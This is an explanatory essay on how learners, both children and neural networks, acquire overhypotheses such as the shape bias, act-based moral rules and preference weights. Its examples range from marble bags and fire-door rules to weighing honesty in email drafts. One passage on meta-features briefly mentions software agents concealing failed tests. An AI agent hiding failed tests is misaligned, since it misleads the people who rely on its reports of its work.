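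A Bayesian learner's prior is what it believes before seeing the data about a case. Critics of Bayesian models often object that a modeller can fit almost anything by choosing the right prior. In *Learning Overhypotheses*, an earlier version of the work, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2006) answer that learning an overhypothesis amounts to learning a prior. The modeller still has to supply the prior at the top level, but it can be much simpler than the one the model learns to apply to a new bag.

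### Why many small categories teach best

The same formula shows how the learner discovers α. If β is 0.5, two marbles from one bag match with probability 0.99 when α is 0.02 and with probability 0.75 when α is 1, so a single matching pair favours the smaller α only slightly. The probability that one pair from each of 32 bags matches is 0.99³² (about 0.73) when α is 0.02 and 0.75³² (about 0.0001) when α is 1, so 32 matching pairs favour the smaller α by about 7,000 to 1.

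Other ways of drawing 64 marbles from single-coloured bags give very different odds:

| Marbles drawn | Odds favouring α = 0.02 over α = 1 |
|---|---|
| 32 from each of 2 bags | about 23 to 1 |
| 4 from each of 16 bags | about 12,000 to 1 |
| 2 from each of 32 bags | about 7,000 to 1 |
| 1 from each of 64 bags | 1 to 1 |

A single marble from a bag doesn't help distinguish the two values of α, because there is no other marble from that bag to compare it with. Drawing 32 marbles from the same bag is wasteful, because after the first few black ones, another black one is unsurprising under either value.

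In the table, four marbles per bag give stronger evidence of uniform bags than two, but this depends on which values of α are compared. If the alternative value is 0.2 instead of 1, two marbles per bag give slightly stronger evidence, with odds of 12 to 1 compared with 11 to 1 for four. Kemp and colleagues considered all values of α and β together and found that two marbles from each of 32 bags gave the strongest evidence of uniform bags. So for a fixed number of objects, their model predicts that two examples from each of many categories teach the shape bias best. Smith and colleagues had used two objects per name, though with only four names.

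In *Acquiring Word Learning Biases*, Sim, Yuan and Xu (2011) came close to testing this prediction. They taught three-year-olds invented names on a laptop for about ten minutes. Some children saw two categories of eight objects, and others saw four categories of four. The arrangement made no detectable difference. The test is weak because neither arrangement used pairs and the experiment had only 48 children, a third of whom received no training.

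After training in which each name went with a surface pattern, children chose by pattern 59 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for untrained children. The trained children did equally well with familiar and new names. Sim and colleagues take this as a sign that children learn about particular categories and about categories in general at the same time, as the Bayesian model does. In Smith and colleagues' four-step account, children learn about particular categories first. But the children took both tests after training, so we can't tell from their equal scores which kind of knowledge came first.

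The Bayesian model can learn a general pattern before it learns the specifics of each case. Kemp and colleagues gave it one pair from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two pairs were mixed, five were white and five were black. The model remained unsure about the contents of any one bag but became fairly sure that bags in this stack were mixed. A learner could similarly become confident that honesty matters in most business emails while remaining unsure how much it matters to any particular client.

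### From colour to shape

To model the shape bias, Kemp and colleagues replaced bags with named categories and gave each dimension its own α and β. Their model received the eight training objects as lists of numbers. Both objects in the first category had shape 1, but one had texture 1 and colour 1 while the other had texture 2 and colour 2. In every category, the two objects matched in shape but not in texture or colour, which was evidence for a small α for shape and larger ones for texture and colour.

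Suppose, with values picked only to show the arithmetic, that training leaves α at 0.5 for shape and 2 for colour and texture, and that each dimension has ten equally common values. The learner sees one object with a new name, then judges whether other objects belong with it. For shape, the formula gives a probability of 0.70 that another member of the category has the same shape, and 0.033 that it has any particular different one. For colour, and likewise for texture, the corresponding figures are 0.40 and 0.067. To compare two candidates, the learner multiplies the probabilities for each dimension:

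- matching shape, different colour: 0.70 × 0.067 = 0.047
- different shape, matching colour: 0.033 × 0.40 = 0.013

Neither candidate matches in texture, so texture cancels out, and the shape match is 3.5 times as probable as the colour match. If a third object matches only in texture, it is as probable as the colour match, and the shape match gets 3.5/5.5, or 64 percent, of the total. The simulation by Kemp and colleagues produced the same pattern as the children, favouring the shape match for both trained and new names, and slightly more strongly for trained ones.

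This also works for shapes that never appeared in training. Someone who has seen only all-black and all-white bags, and then draws a green marble from a new one, can predict more green if they have learned that each bag has one colour, but not if they have learned only that each bag is all black or all white. The model can make this prediction because α measures how uniform the bags are, regardless of colour. Even if green makes up only 1 percent of the overall mix, one green marble at α = 0.02 implies that about 98 percent of the bag is green. However, Kemp and colleagues had to reserve places for unseen values, allowing ten shapes when the training set contained only four. They also assumed that the model could recognize a new shape as a shape.

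Every dimension starts with the same prior, so the equations alone don't explain why Samuelson failed to teach a material bias. One possible reason is the children's existing vocabulary. Another, suggested by Sim and colleagues, is that material is harder to notice than shape. That would also explain why Sim and colleagues succeeded in teaching a pattern bias.

### Different biases for different kinds of thing

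Children learn words for substances as well as objects. Things called "cup" have the same shape, but things called "glitter" do not, so a single α for shape would be a compromise that fits neither kind of word. Kemp and colleagues therefore extended the model to sort categories into kinds, each with its own α and β for every dimension.

The model infers the number of kinds from the data. It starts from a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, named after diners who tend to join crowded tables. A new category joins an existing kind with probability proportional to the number of categories already in it, and starts a new kind with probability proportional to a small constant, which Kemp and colleagues set at 0.5. If four categories have split evenly into two kinds, a fifth has a 44 percent chance of joining each and an 11 percent chance of starting a third, before the model considers the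 fifth category's features. The rule favours few kinds, so the model adds one only when doing so fits the data noticeably better.

Kemp and colleagues tested this with two objects from each of four categories. In two categories, the objects were solid and matched in shape but not material. In the other two, they were non-solid and matched in material but not shape. The model found both kinds, and it matched a new solid object by shape and a new non-solid one by material. β represents the fact that members of one kind are usually solid, so the model can place a new solid object in that kind. It then extends the object's name by shape because that kind's α for shape is small. The same model can reproduce the training result in which children learned one rule for objects with eyes and another for objects without.

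A bias can also be specific to a setting. In the experiment by Sim and colleagues, two stuffed animals supposedly taught the children words from the animals' own language, a story meant to discourage the children from relying on existing habits. The children may have learned that pattern matters in that language without changing their view of English, which would amount to learning a new kind.

### The trouble with unnamed pairs

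In the study by Smith and colleagues, children trained with unnamed pairs did not come to favour shape for new names. The model does not reproduce this result because, in the model, a name only indicates which objects belong together. Kemp and colleagues therefore predict that children should have learned just as well without names, provided they understood that each pair was a category.

They suggest that the children may have noticed the matching shapes without understanding this. A 2010 experiment by Kathryn Dewar and Fei Xu, which Sim and colleagues describe, offers some support. Nine-month-olds watched an experimenter take four objects of the same shape from each of three boxes. They then looked longer when the objects from a fourth box did not match each other, which suggests that they expected each box to hold one shape. The box showed which objects went together, so the infants did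 not need names. But names may still matter for choosing an object by shape, which is a different task from looking longer at a surprising one.

The other possibility is that names do more than mark groups. *Interactions of Linguistic and Domain Overhypotheses in Category Learning* (2020) describes a hierarchical model with separate biases for labels and for the type of thing being learned. The model adds the two biases together, and they interact very little in its simulations. The paper leaves a comparison with human data to future work, so it shows how names could have a special role but isn't evidence that they do.

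### What the data support and what a network learns

Kemp and colleagues describe the best conclusion to draw from the data but make no claim about how a brain would reach it. A neural network trained on the same data may not reach it. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small language models on sentences about invented objects. Within each category, the shape word stayed the same while the words for colour and texture varied. Kemp and colleagues' model gave an α of 0.005 for these sentences, which indicates a very strong shape bias. When Cacioli scrambled which feature stayed constant from one category to the next, α rose to 0.78.

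For the nouns they had trained on, the networks always preferred the right shape word to a wrong one, but for new nouns they scored only 51 to 52 percent, where guessing would score 50. Cacioli concludes that they had not formed the overhypothesis. However, in the main test the networks never saw an example of the new category. Knowing that α is small doesn't help a learner predict the colour of the first marble from a bag, so a perfect Bayesian learner would also have had to guess.

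In a fairer follow-up test, Cacioli gave the networks one sentence describing an object with a new name. The correct shape word then moved up their ranking of possible answers from an average of 5.65 to 4.28. But it moved up almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the networks had not connected the shape with the name. Part of the problem may have been that they had never trained on the new nouns and represented them all almost identically, so they couldn't learn a separate meaning for each from one sentence. Having the right regularity in the data may therefore not be enough, though these networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 26 million parameters.

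### From categories to choices

The same idea can be carried over to choices. The version here is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model that Kemp and colleagues proposed. Let y be how strongly a user prefers one draft to another, and suppose that

y = Σ w_d Δx_d + noise.

Δx_d is the difference between the drafts on dimension d, and w_d is how much that dimension matters to the user in this situation. Across situations, w_d has a mean of zero and a variance of τ_d². A dimension with a large τ_d² often matters a lot, in one direction or the other, while one with a τ_d² close to zero hardly ever matters. τ_d² plays the same role for choices as α does for categories, except that a *small* α marks the dimension that matters.

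The model learns these variances from past situations. Suppose honesty had a weight of 2 in three situations, where people chose between two job references, two apologies or two product descriptions, but −2 in a fourth, where someone wanted the more misleading text. With the mean fixed at zero, the variance is the average squared weight, which is 4. If shortness had a weight of 0.1 in two of the situations and −0.1 in the other two, its variance would be 0.01.

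Now take the user with the missed deadline, who prefers the short, honest email to the long, misleading one. Leave formality aside, and let y = 1, with both differences equal to 1 and a noise variance of 1. If the weights and the noise are normally distributed and independent, the best estimate of each weight is

ŵ_d = y τ_d² Δx_d / (Σ τ_j² Δx_j² + σ²),

where the sum runs over all the dimensions and σ² is the noise variance. Since both differences equal 1, each dimension gets a share of the observed preference in proportion to its variance.

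| | Estimated weight on honesty | Estimated weight on shortness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier learning (both variances 1) | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Learned variances (4 and 0.01) | 4/5.01 = 0.80 | 0.01/5.01 = 0.002 |

If the next choice were between an honest but long email and a misleading but short one, the model without earlier learning would be indifferent, because its weights cancel out. The model with the learned variances would favour the honest email by 0.80. That estimate is far from certain, because its standard deviation is 0.90, which leaves a roughly one in five chance that this user's weight on honesty is negative.

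Learning the variances still requires choices that separate honesty from shortness. If every honest text in the earlier situations had also been the shorter one by the same amount, variances of 0.01 for honesty and 4 for shortness would have fitted just as well. Repeated choices in each situation also help, as a second marble from each bag does, because a real weight persists from one choice to the next while noise does not.

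Statisticians already use models of this form. *Probabilistic Joint Feature Selection for Multi-task Learning* (Xiong, Bi and colleagues, 2018) gives every feature a zero-mean weight in each task and a single variance that all the tasks share. The method alternates between fitting each task's weights with the variances fixed and updating the variances with the tasks' models fixed. A feature whose variance shrinks to zero drops out of every task. This worked better than fitting each task separately, on both artificial data and records used to predict the course of lung cancer. One version predicts yes-or-no outcomes, which is closer to ordinary preference data. *Uncertainty in Multitask Transfer Learning* (2018) presents one neural approximation, which learns a prior over a network's weights from many tasks.

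A shared variance for each feature doesn't help with a feature that hasn't appeared before. In *Learning a Meta-Level Prior for Feature Relevance from Multiple Related Tasks*, Lee, Chatalbashev and colleagues predict a feature's relevance from its properties, which they call meta-features. Their method can therefore transfer between tasks that share no features, and it improved predictions of people's ratings. For an AI model, one such property might be that an option leaves someone with a false belief. Misleading emails and software agents' concealment of failed tests share this property, so experience with the emails could lead the model to expect the concealment to matter more.

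### Relevance and direction

The model assumes that honesty probably matters, but because the mean is zero, it favors neither direction. If the user had preferred the misleading draft just as strongly (y = −1), the estimated weight on honesty would have been −0.80.

A non-zero mean would also capture which direction users usually prefer. The four past weights on honesty (2, 2, 2 and −2) have a mean of 1 and a variance of 3. A model that uses this mean predicts that a new user will prefer the honest draft before seeing any of their choices. If the user then prefers the misleading draft, with y = −1, the estimate falls only to −0.50 because it combines that choice with the earlier mean.

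Once the mean can differ from zero, a small variance no longer shows that a dimension is irrelevant. If honesty had a weight of 2 in every past situation, its variance would be zero because everyone agreed about it. A mean of zero doesn't show irrelevance either. Train (2010), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, discusses anglers choosing between fishing sites, some of whom like having a campground there while others dislike it. If the two groups were equally large and felt equally strongly, the average weight on campgrounds would be zero, even though campgrounds affected every angler's choice. A measure of relevance therefore has to use both the mean and the variance, for example by adding the squared mean to the variance. For honesty in the four past situations, this gives 1 + 3 = 4, the same value the zero-mean model learned.

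## How people learn which features moral rules depend on

A child who sees someone get into trouble has to work out what the rule was. Like a chosen email, the offence has many features, and the rule may depend on only one. Experiments with adults suggest that people work out a new rule partly by expecting it to resemble the rules they already know, which is the same kind of learning as the shape bias.

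### Two rules that fit the same offence

Suppose an office has a rule about its fire door. The rule might forbid propping the door open. This is an act-based rule, which forbids intentionally producing an outcome but not merely allowing it. Or the rule might forbid leaving the door open, whoever opened it. This is a consequence-based rule, which also forbids letting the outcome happen or continue. An employee who walks past a door that a colleague propped open would break only the consequence-based rule. The colleague would break either rule, so a newcomer who hears a manager reprimand the colleague can't tell which one the office has.

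Many familiar moral rules are act-based. May (2023) points out in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that "Don't steal" forbids a person's own thefts but does not require anyone to prevent other people's. Some psychologists trace such distinctions to emotional reactions, and others to an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that people instead infer the distinction from examples, using the "size principle" from research on word learning.

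According to the size principle, when one hypothesis is contained in another and both fit the examples, the smaller one gains support as examples accumulate. May illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times without getting more than a five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls. But each number comes up one time in six on the smallest die and one time in ten on the largest, so every roll favours the smallest over the largest by 10 to 6. After twelve rolls the odds are about 460 to 1. If the friend owns one die of each size, there is an 83 percent chance that she is rolling the six-sided one.

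The offences against an act-based rule are likewise a subset of the offences against the matching consequence-based rule. Suppose half the offences against a consequence-based rule about fire doors consist of walking past an open one. One reprimand for propping a door open would then favour the act-based rule by 2 to 1, and four would favour it by 16 to 1. A single reprimand for walking past an open door would rule out the act-based rule.

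People do generalize narrowly in this way. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, describes participants who learned a rule from cases in which someone's action caused an outcome. They applied it to other actions that caused such outcomes, but not to failures to prevent them.

The arithmetic assumes that the reprimands are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If the manager only notices the person holding the doorstop, he will reprimand the same people under either rule, and the newcomer can't use the lack of other cases to tell which rule applies. Comparisons used to train AI models can have the same gap. If every rejected answer states something false, and none merely leaves a user's mistake uncorrected, the data will seem to support a rule against saying false things over a rule against leaving people misinformed. Whether that conclusion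 is right depends on why the data has no rejected answers of the second kind.

### Three experiments on earlier rules

In the fire-door example, one reprimand gives odds of only 2 to 1. Yet *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred an act-based rule from a single intentional offence. This suggests that people lean toward act-based rules before they see any examples.

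Ayars and Nichols suggest that this leaning is learned, though it could be innate. On their account, it is an overhypothesis that people form because most of the rules they learn are act-based, which leads them to expect the next one to be act-based too. In the office example, one reprimand for propping the door open would take a newcomer from 90 to 95 percent sure that the rule was act-based. A newcomer who began 90 percent sure that it was consequence-based would still be 82 percent sure after the same reprimand.

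If the expectation comes from earlier rules, changing those rules should change it. In their first study, Ayars and Nichols taught some participants three consequence-based rules and others three act-based rules. Everyone then learned a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new one also prohibited allowing the outcome.

The consequence-based rules might simply have put the idea of allowing something into people's heads. The second study partly addresses this possibility, because everyone in it saw at least one consequence-based rule. Participants who had seen three were more likely than those who had seen one to expect the new rule to be consequence-based. A hierarchical model predicts this difference, since several bags of marbles provide more evidence about the stack than one does. But seeing three rules would also remind people of the idea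 more often than seeing one, so the study doesn't fully exclude the simpler explanation.

In the third study, some participants saw examples of strict-liability laws, under which people can be guilty of causing an outcome by accident, while others saw examples of act-based laws. The strict-liability group was more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents. Earlier rules can therefore affect at least two judgements about a new rule: whether it matters if someone caused the outcome or only allowed it, and whether it matters if they intended it.

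These results are the closest human parallel to the learning that an AI model would need. Participants learned something about which features rules depend on and applied it to a rule they had not seen before. This took only a handful of rules, even though they had been learning rules all their lives. But the change may have been limited to the experiment. Participants could have concluded that *this experimenter's* rules tend to be consequence-based, without changing what they expected of rules elsewhere.

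Other experiments suggest that people learn a lesson more easily when the same consideration keeps deciding the outcome. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, participants faced 13 dilemmas. Weighing costs and benefits tended to turn out well for some participants, while following moral rules did for others. About half of each group chose the cost–benefit option in the first dilemma, but those rewarded for following rules changed their behaviour less afterwards. One likely reason is that weighing costs and benefits was the same strategy each time, whereas the relevant rule differed from dilemma to dilemma, which made the lesson harder to apply to a new one.

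### Do children acquire the expectation this way?

Ayars and Nichols claim only that people might acquire the bias toward act-based rules from experience. Evidence that adults can revise an expectation does not show how they first acquired it, since an innate expectation could also be revised. We also cannot assume that children learn as adults do, because *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* reports differences in how the two groups learn general principles about causes.

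Moral nativists think that people are born with much of the structure of morality. In *Elements of Moral Cognition*, John Mikhail describes a moral grammar, a complex and largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles comparable to the grammar of a language. Nativists make a "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which is that children learn subtle rules from what seems to be too little evidence. According to May, Nichols replies that the evidence is plentiful. Adults tell children what the rules are, and recorded conversations suggest that they often talk only about what the child should or shouldn't do. A child who hears mostly about actions has good reason to expect act-based rules.

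Nichols's 2021 book *Rational rules* extends the statistical approach to other features of moral thinking, such as the assumption that people may do whatever no rule forbids. The size principle can also explain why people distinguish intended harm from merely foreseen harm. May gives the example of making a classmate cry to create a diversion, as opposed to making her cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a child who hears only about intended harms should suspect that the rule covers only those.

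Critics object that a child must already have the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong to compare a rule against intended harm with a rule against foreseen harm. Nichols accepts that his theory does not explain how children get these concepts. Children could still learn which of these features a rule depends on, but the theory covers only part of moral development.

Critics also say that choosing between two or three ready-made rules is much simpler than what children eventually master, including self-defence, duress, negligence and the duty to rescue. May, who is more sympathetic, adds that many of the ways people wrong each other are omissions or careless side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Under the size principle, children can learn broader rules when they see evidence for them, but a full theory would have to show that they do see such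 evidence, and for roughly the right rules.

Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, doubts the evidence that morality is innate but also finds gaps in the evidence that it is learned. Mathematical models and laboratory experiments, she argues, can show how people could learn morality, but finding out how they actually learn it also requires watching children in everyday life. The recorded conversations provide some of that evidence. She is more critical of the evidence for nativism. A famous 2007 experiment seemed to show that babies of six to ten months prefer a shape that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Critics later noticed that the helper appeared alongside an attractive bouncing movement and the hinderer alongside a collision, so the babies might have been reacting to those. Other laboratories have found the preference in only 37 percent of their experiments. Weak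 evidence for innate morality leaves open the possibility that children learn act-based rules from examples, but doesn't establish that they do.

### Learning how much each principle counts

Moral rules often conflict, so a learner also has to find out how much weight people give to each consideration. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model this for one kind of conflict, between the interests of different people. Their learner assumes that a person's concern for others rests on a few principles, including kinship, shared group membership, reciprocity and a general concern for everyone. Leaving aside personal attachments, person *i*'s concern for person *j* is

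α_ij = Σ w_p f_p(i, j),

where f_p is 1 if principle *p* applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and w_p is the weight that *i* gives the principle.

Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.3 on herself, 0.4 on kin, 0.2 on her group and 0.1 on people in general (the numbers are invented). Her sister belongs to her group, so her concern for her sister is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for a neighbour in the same group and 0.1 for an outsider. The model multiplies her own gains and losses by 0.3, and everyone else's by 0.7 times her concern for them. If she can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 15, her loss counts as 3. The other person's gain counts as 7.35 for her sister, 3.15 for the neighbour and 1.05 for the outsider. She will therefore probably help her sister, may well help the neighbour and will probably not help the outsider.

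An observer who saw her help only her sister could not tell whether she did so because of kinship or group membership. If she also helped the neighbour, group membership would be the more likely reason. The learner makes such inferences about individuals while also estimating each group's average weights, so what it learns about some members helps it predict the others.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model in simulations, not on people. In a simulated society of 20 agents, the learner mostly saw decisions by its relatives and members of its own group. It soon inferred their values but remained very uncertain about those of the other group. Training an AI model on the choices of a narrow set of annotators would similarly give it little evidence about everyone else's values.

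The learner also starts with the list of principles and only has to weight them. It learns what a group's members typically care about, but the simulations fixed how much members vary. The models of names use that variation to identify relevant dimensions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss how much structure to build into a machine. A machine with too little would have to learn separately how much each person matters, which would be slow and generalize badly, while one with too much might be unable to represent the values people hold.

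Working out what others value is separate from adopting their values. In the model, a learner moves its weights toward those of the people it cares about, and also adjusts them to fit its attachments to particular individuals. The second process resembles something May finds missing from Nichols's theory. Many Americans changed their view of homosexuality after people they loved came out as gay, which doesn't look like inferring a rule from a sample of offences. In one set of simulations, a quarter of the agents in each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, and impartial principles dominated after three generations. Without the adjustment to attachments, values hardly changed.

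### Learning what someone else likes

Children also have to infer preferences that have nothing to do with morality. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains the results of several experiments using a model that economists use to study consumers. In this model, an option's value is the sum of contributions from its features, as in the email example, and the probability of choosing one of two options follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

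In one experiment, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys, then picked the toy that Squirrel liked from a set of three. Each child did this twice. On average, they chose the disc 0.96 times out of two when every toy in the box was a red disc, 1.29 times when half were, and 1.67 times when only 18 percent were. The children were sensitive to what Squirrel left in the box as well as to what he took. A puppet with no preference would draw five discs in a row about once in 32 attempts from the box with half discs, but only about once in 5,300 from the box with 18 percent.

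Younger children have not yet learned that tastes differ. In a 1997 study by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, toddlers saw an adult enjoy raw broccoli and grimace at crackers, the reverse of what most toddlers like. When the adult asked for food, 14-month-olds offered broccoli only 12.5 percent of the time, while 18-month-olds did so 69 percent of the time. Lucas and colleagues show that a rational learner could make the same shift. Assuming that everyone has the same tastes is simpler, and it explains a small number of choices well, especially when most of them are the child's own. As the child sees more choices that conflict with this assumption, separate tastes become the better explanation. A preference model that scores an answer the same way regardless of who is asking also treats everyone as having the same tastes.

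Children limit how far they extend what they learn. Two-year-olds who shared an adult's taste in toys were more likely to trust that adult's judgement about a new toy than about a new food. But Lucas and colleagues warn that if someone makes a choice because of a feature children don't readily notice, children may attribute the choice to another feature that happens to accompany it.

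## What makes a neural network favour one feature over another

Neural networks, like children, can settle on the wrong feature when the right one is harder to detect. The causes are easier to study in networks because researchers can control everything a network learns from. Developers rarely specify which features a network should use. They supply examples and a measure of error, and the network develops its preferences during training. Which features it favours depends mainly on how well each one predicts the right answer, how easily the network can extract it from the input, and how often the training examples separate it from other features.

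### How reducing errors creates a preference

Suppose a simple network learns to tell balls from cubes, and in training every ball is red and every cube is blue. Its score is a weighted sum of a colour signal and a shape signal, and should be +1 for a ball and −1 for a cube. Colour is easy to read from an image, so for illustration let its signal be +3 for red and −3 for blue, while the shape signal is only +1 for a ball and −1 for a cube. Both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the remaining error and the strength of its signal, so the colour weight grows three times as fast as the shape weight. Because the colour signal is also three times as strong, colour contributes nine times as much to the score. When the error reaches zero, the weights stop changing, and colour supplies 0.9 of the score and shape 0.1. Given a blue ball, the network computes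 −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and classifies it as a cube.

If 1 percent of the training objects have the opposite colour, only shape predicts every label, so with enough training the network will come to rely on shape alone. But it first reaches roughly the same 90:10 split, and the remaining shift to shape is nearly 300 times slower than the initial learning. If 10 percent of the objects have the opposite colour, that shift is only about 30 times slower.

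In more complex networks, the easier feature's advantage can persist after training. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets with two features. They separately varied predictivity (how well a feature predicted the label) and availability (how easily a network could extract it). Linear models, like the one above, balanced the two features almost optimally. Adding one layer of nonlinear units made networks rely too much on the more available feature, and deeper networks did so even more. In a version with pictures, where the features were the colours of a circle and a square, an image network favoured the colour of the larger shape even when it was the less reliable guide to the label.

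A feature's availability and its correlation with the true label are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a misleading feature's measured availability rises with that correlation.

### A shape bias from twelve objects

In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake gave networks a version of the training that had taught 17-month-olds the shape bias. Each object was a list of 60 ones and zeros, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. The list fed into a layer of 30 units, which fed into one output unit per name. Objects with the same name always had the same shape, but their colours and textures varied at random.

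Like the children, the networks had to choose between a shape match, a colour match and a texture match for a new object. Feinman and Lake took the network's choice to be the match whose activity in the 30 units was most similar to the new object's. Untrained networks chose almost evenly among the three. After training on three examples of each of four categories, they chose the shape match 80 percent of the time, even though every shape, colour and texture in the test was new. With six examples of each of two categories, they chose it 71 percent of the time. The toddlers had reached about the same level with two examples of each of four categories, but they also heard other words at home.

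The transfer likely happened because shape always arrived through the same 20 inputs. Training strengthened the connections from those inputs because doing so reduced naming errors, so a new shape also strongly affected the 30 units. The network's design therefore already included shape as a dimension.

A second network had to extract shape from pictures, and needed more data. It reached a shape bias of 75 percent after six examples of each of eight categories, or 48 pictures. When Feinman and Lake organized the names by colour instead, six pictures were enough for a colour bias of 73 percent. They point out that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel, while a shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

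They also tested whether networks, like children, learn words faster as they develop a shape bias. Twenty image networks learned 36 shape names, 12 colour names and 12 texture names together, in proportions based on children's early vocabulary. When a network's shape choices increased faster, it also tended to learn shape names faster (average correlation 0.53). Networks with larger overall gains in shape choices also learned more names (0.76). The corresponding correlations in a 2004 study of eight toddlers were 0.75 and 0.81.

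These correlations don't show that the bias speeds up learning, since learning shape names could itself produce the bias. A better test would give only some networks the bias in advance and compare how quickly the two groups learn new names. Feinman and Lake suggest something close to this for large image models.

### Colour words and shape words

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues varied the kinds of words a network learned. The network controlled an agent in a simulated room with two objects. It received a single word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and gained ten points for bumping into the right object or lost ten for bumping into the wrong one. It also learned ambiguous words. For example, "dax" might always be paired with a black pencil, while no other word was paired with a pencil or anything black. In the test, the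 agent had to find a dax, choosing between a blue pencil and a black fork.

Agents that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour. Agents that had learned eight of each also chose by colour. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because the image consists of red, green and blue values, so the network receives colour directly but has to compute shape. Agents developed a clear shape bias only after learning 20 shape words and no colour words. Vocabulary can therefore override the advantage of an easier feature. The experiment doesn't show how many shape words it would take to outweigh eight colour words, because no group learned both kinds of word in unequal numbers.

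### The dispute over image models

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a large image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They showed it photographs of objects from Linda Smith's shape-bias experiments, and it matched the objects by shape rather than colour 68 percent of the time. They then trained 15 copies that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their shape bias averaged 63 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The bias also fluctuated during training. When the researchers built a second network on top of the first to learn new names from single examples, the second network inherited the first one's bias. Preference models could inherit biases from their underlying language models in the same way.

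Hill and colleagues attributed this shape bias to ImageNet's categories, more of which depend on shape than on colour. But many of those categories also have a characteristic texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture correctly, they named the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

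Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the network did not need to learn whole shapes, because small patches of an image were enough to identify most ImageNet objects. A network restricted to patches of nine by nine pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses 70 percent of the time. The researchers therefore repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which largely preserved shapes but made texture useless as a clue. The restricted network's score fell to 10 percent. ResNet-50, trained from scratch on the repainted images, chose by shape 81 percent of the time in the cat-and-elephant test. Its architecture was the same, so the change in the data had reversed its preference for texture.

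The size of the original bias depended heavily on the test. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) noticed that the texture in those images also covered the background, while in experiments with children it covers only the object. They used a matching task like the children's and gradually removed the background texture. The standard ResNet-50 went from choosing shape about 2 percent of the time to slightly more than half, and several other networks reached 70 to 80 percent. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, as in the child experiments, the shape bias was generally weaker, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large.

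Such a test can mislead when the matching shapes are in the same position. In one control, an untrained ResNet-50 showed a strong shape bias under that condition, probably because the shapes' pixels overlapped. With unfamiliar objects in random positions, the untrained network chose at chance, while the trained version still favoured shape more than the untrained one did.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether setting cues against each other measures reliance. A network may follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict without needing it on ordinary images. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy, and people kept 98 percent. When they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled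 the pieces, which destroys local shape, the ResNet-50 kept only 28 percent, and people kept 76 percent. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training procedure kept 62 percent after the shuffling, so the architecture alone did not cause the standard model's large drop.

This method also has flaws, because shuffling adds artificial edges and smoothing leaves some texture. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the textures in the earlier conflict images contained contours and other bits of local shape. But both studies found that older networks depended heavily on small-scale detail and that different training could reduce this dependence. Burgert and colleagues also found that the same architecture relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, which suggests that networks adapt to whatever is informative in their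 data.

For preferences about emails, a developer would therefore need to test the model on choices where honesty and brevity conflict, and also to know how well it judges honesty when all the drafts are equally long.

### Images, descriptions and children

More recent models can learn a category from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested this in Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, which accept both images and text and have since been replaced by newer models. They photographed simple blocks in ten shapes and four colours, then gave the models either the photographs or descriptions such as "a red cube". In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube.

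The models generally favoured shape over colour. In both tasks with invented names, the preference was stronger with photographs than with descriptions. In a third task, which asked for the odd one out, two models showed the opposite pattern, though the reversal was statistically significant only for Claude. Mentioning colour first in a description also made the models more likely to generalize by colour. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat word order as a sign of relevance, since people tend to mention what matters. Both orders gave the same information about the object, so presentation affects more than how easily a model can extract a feature.

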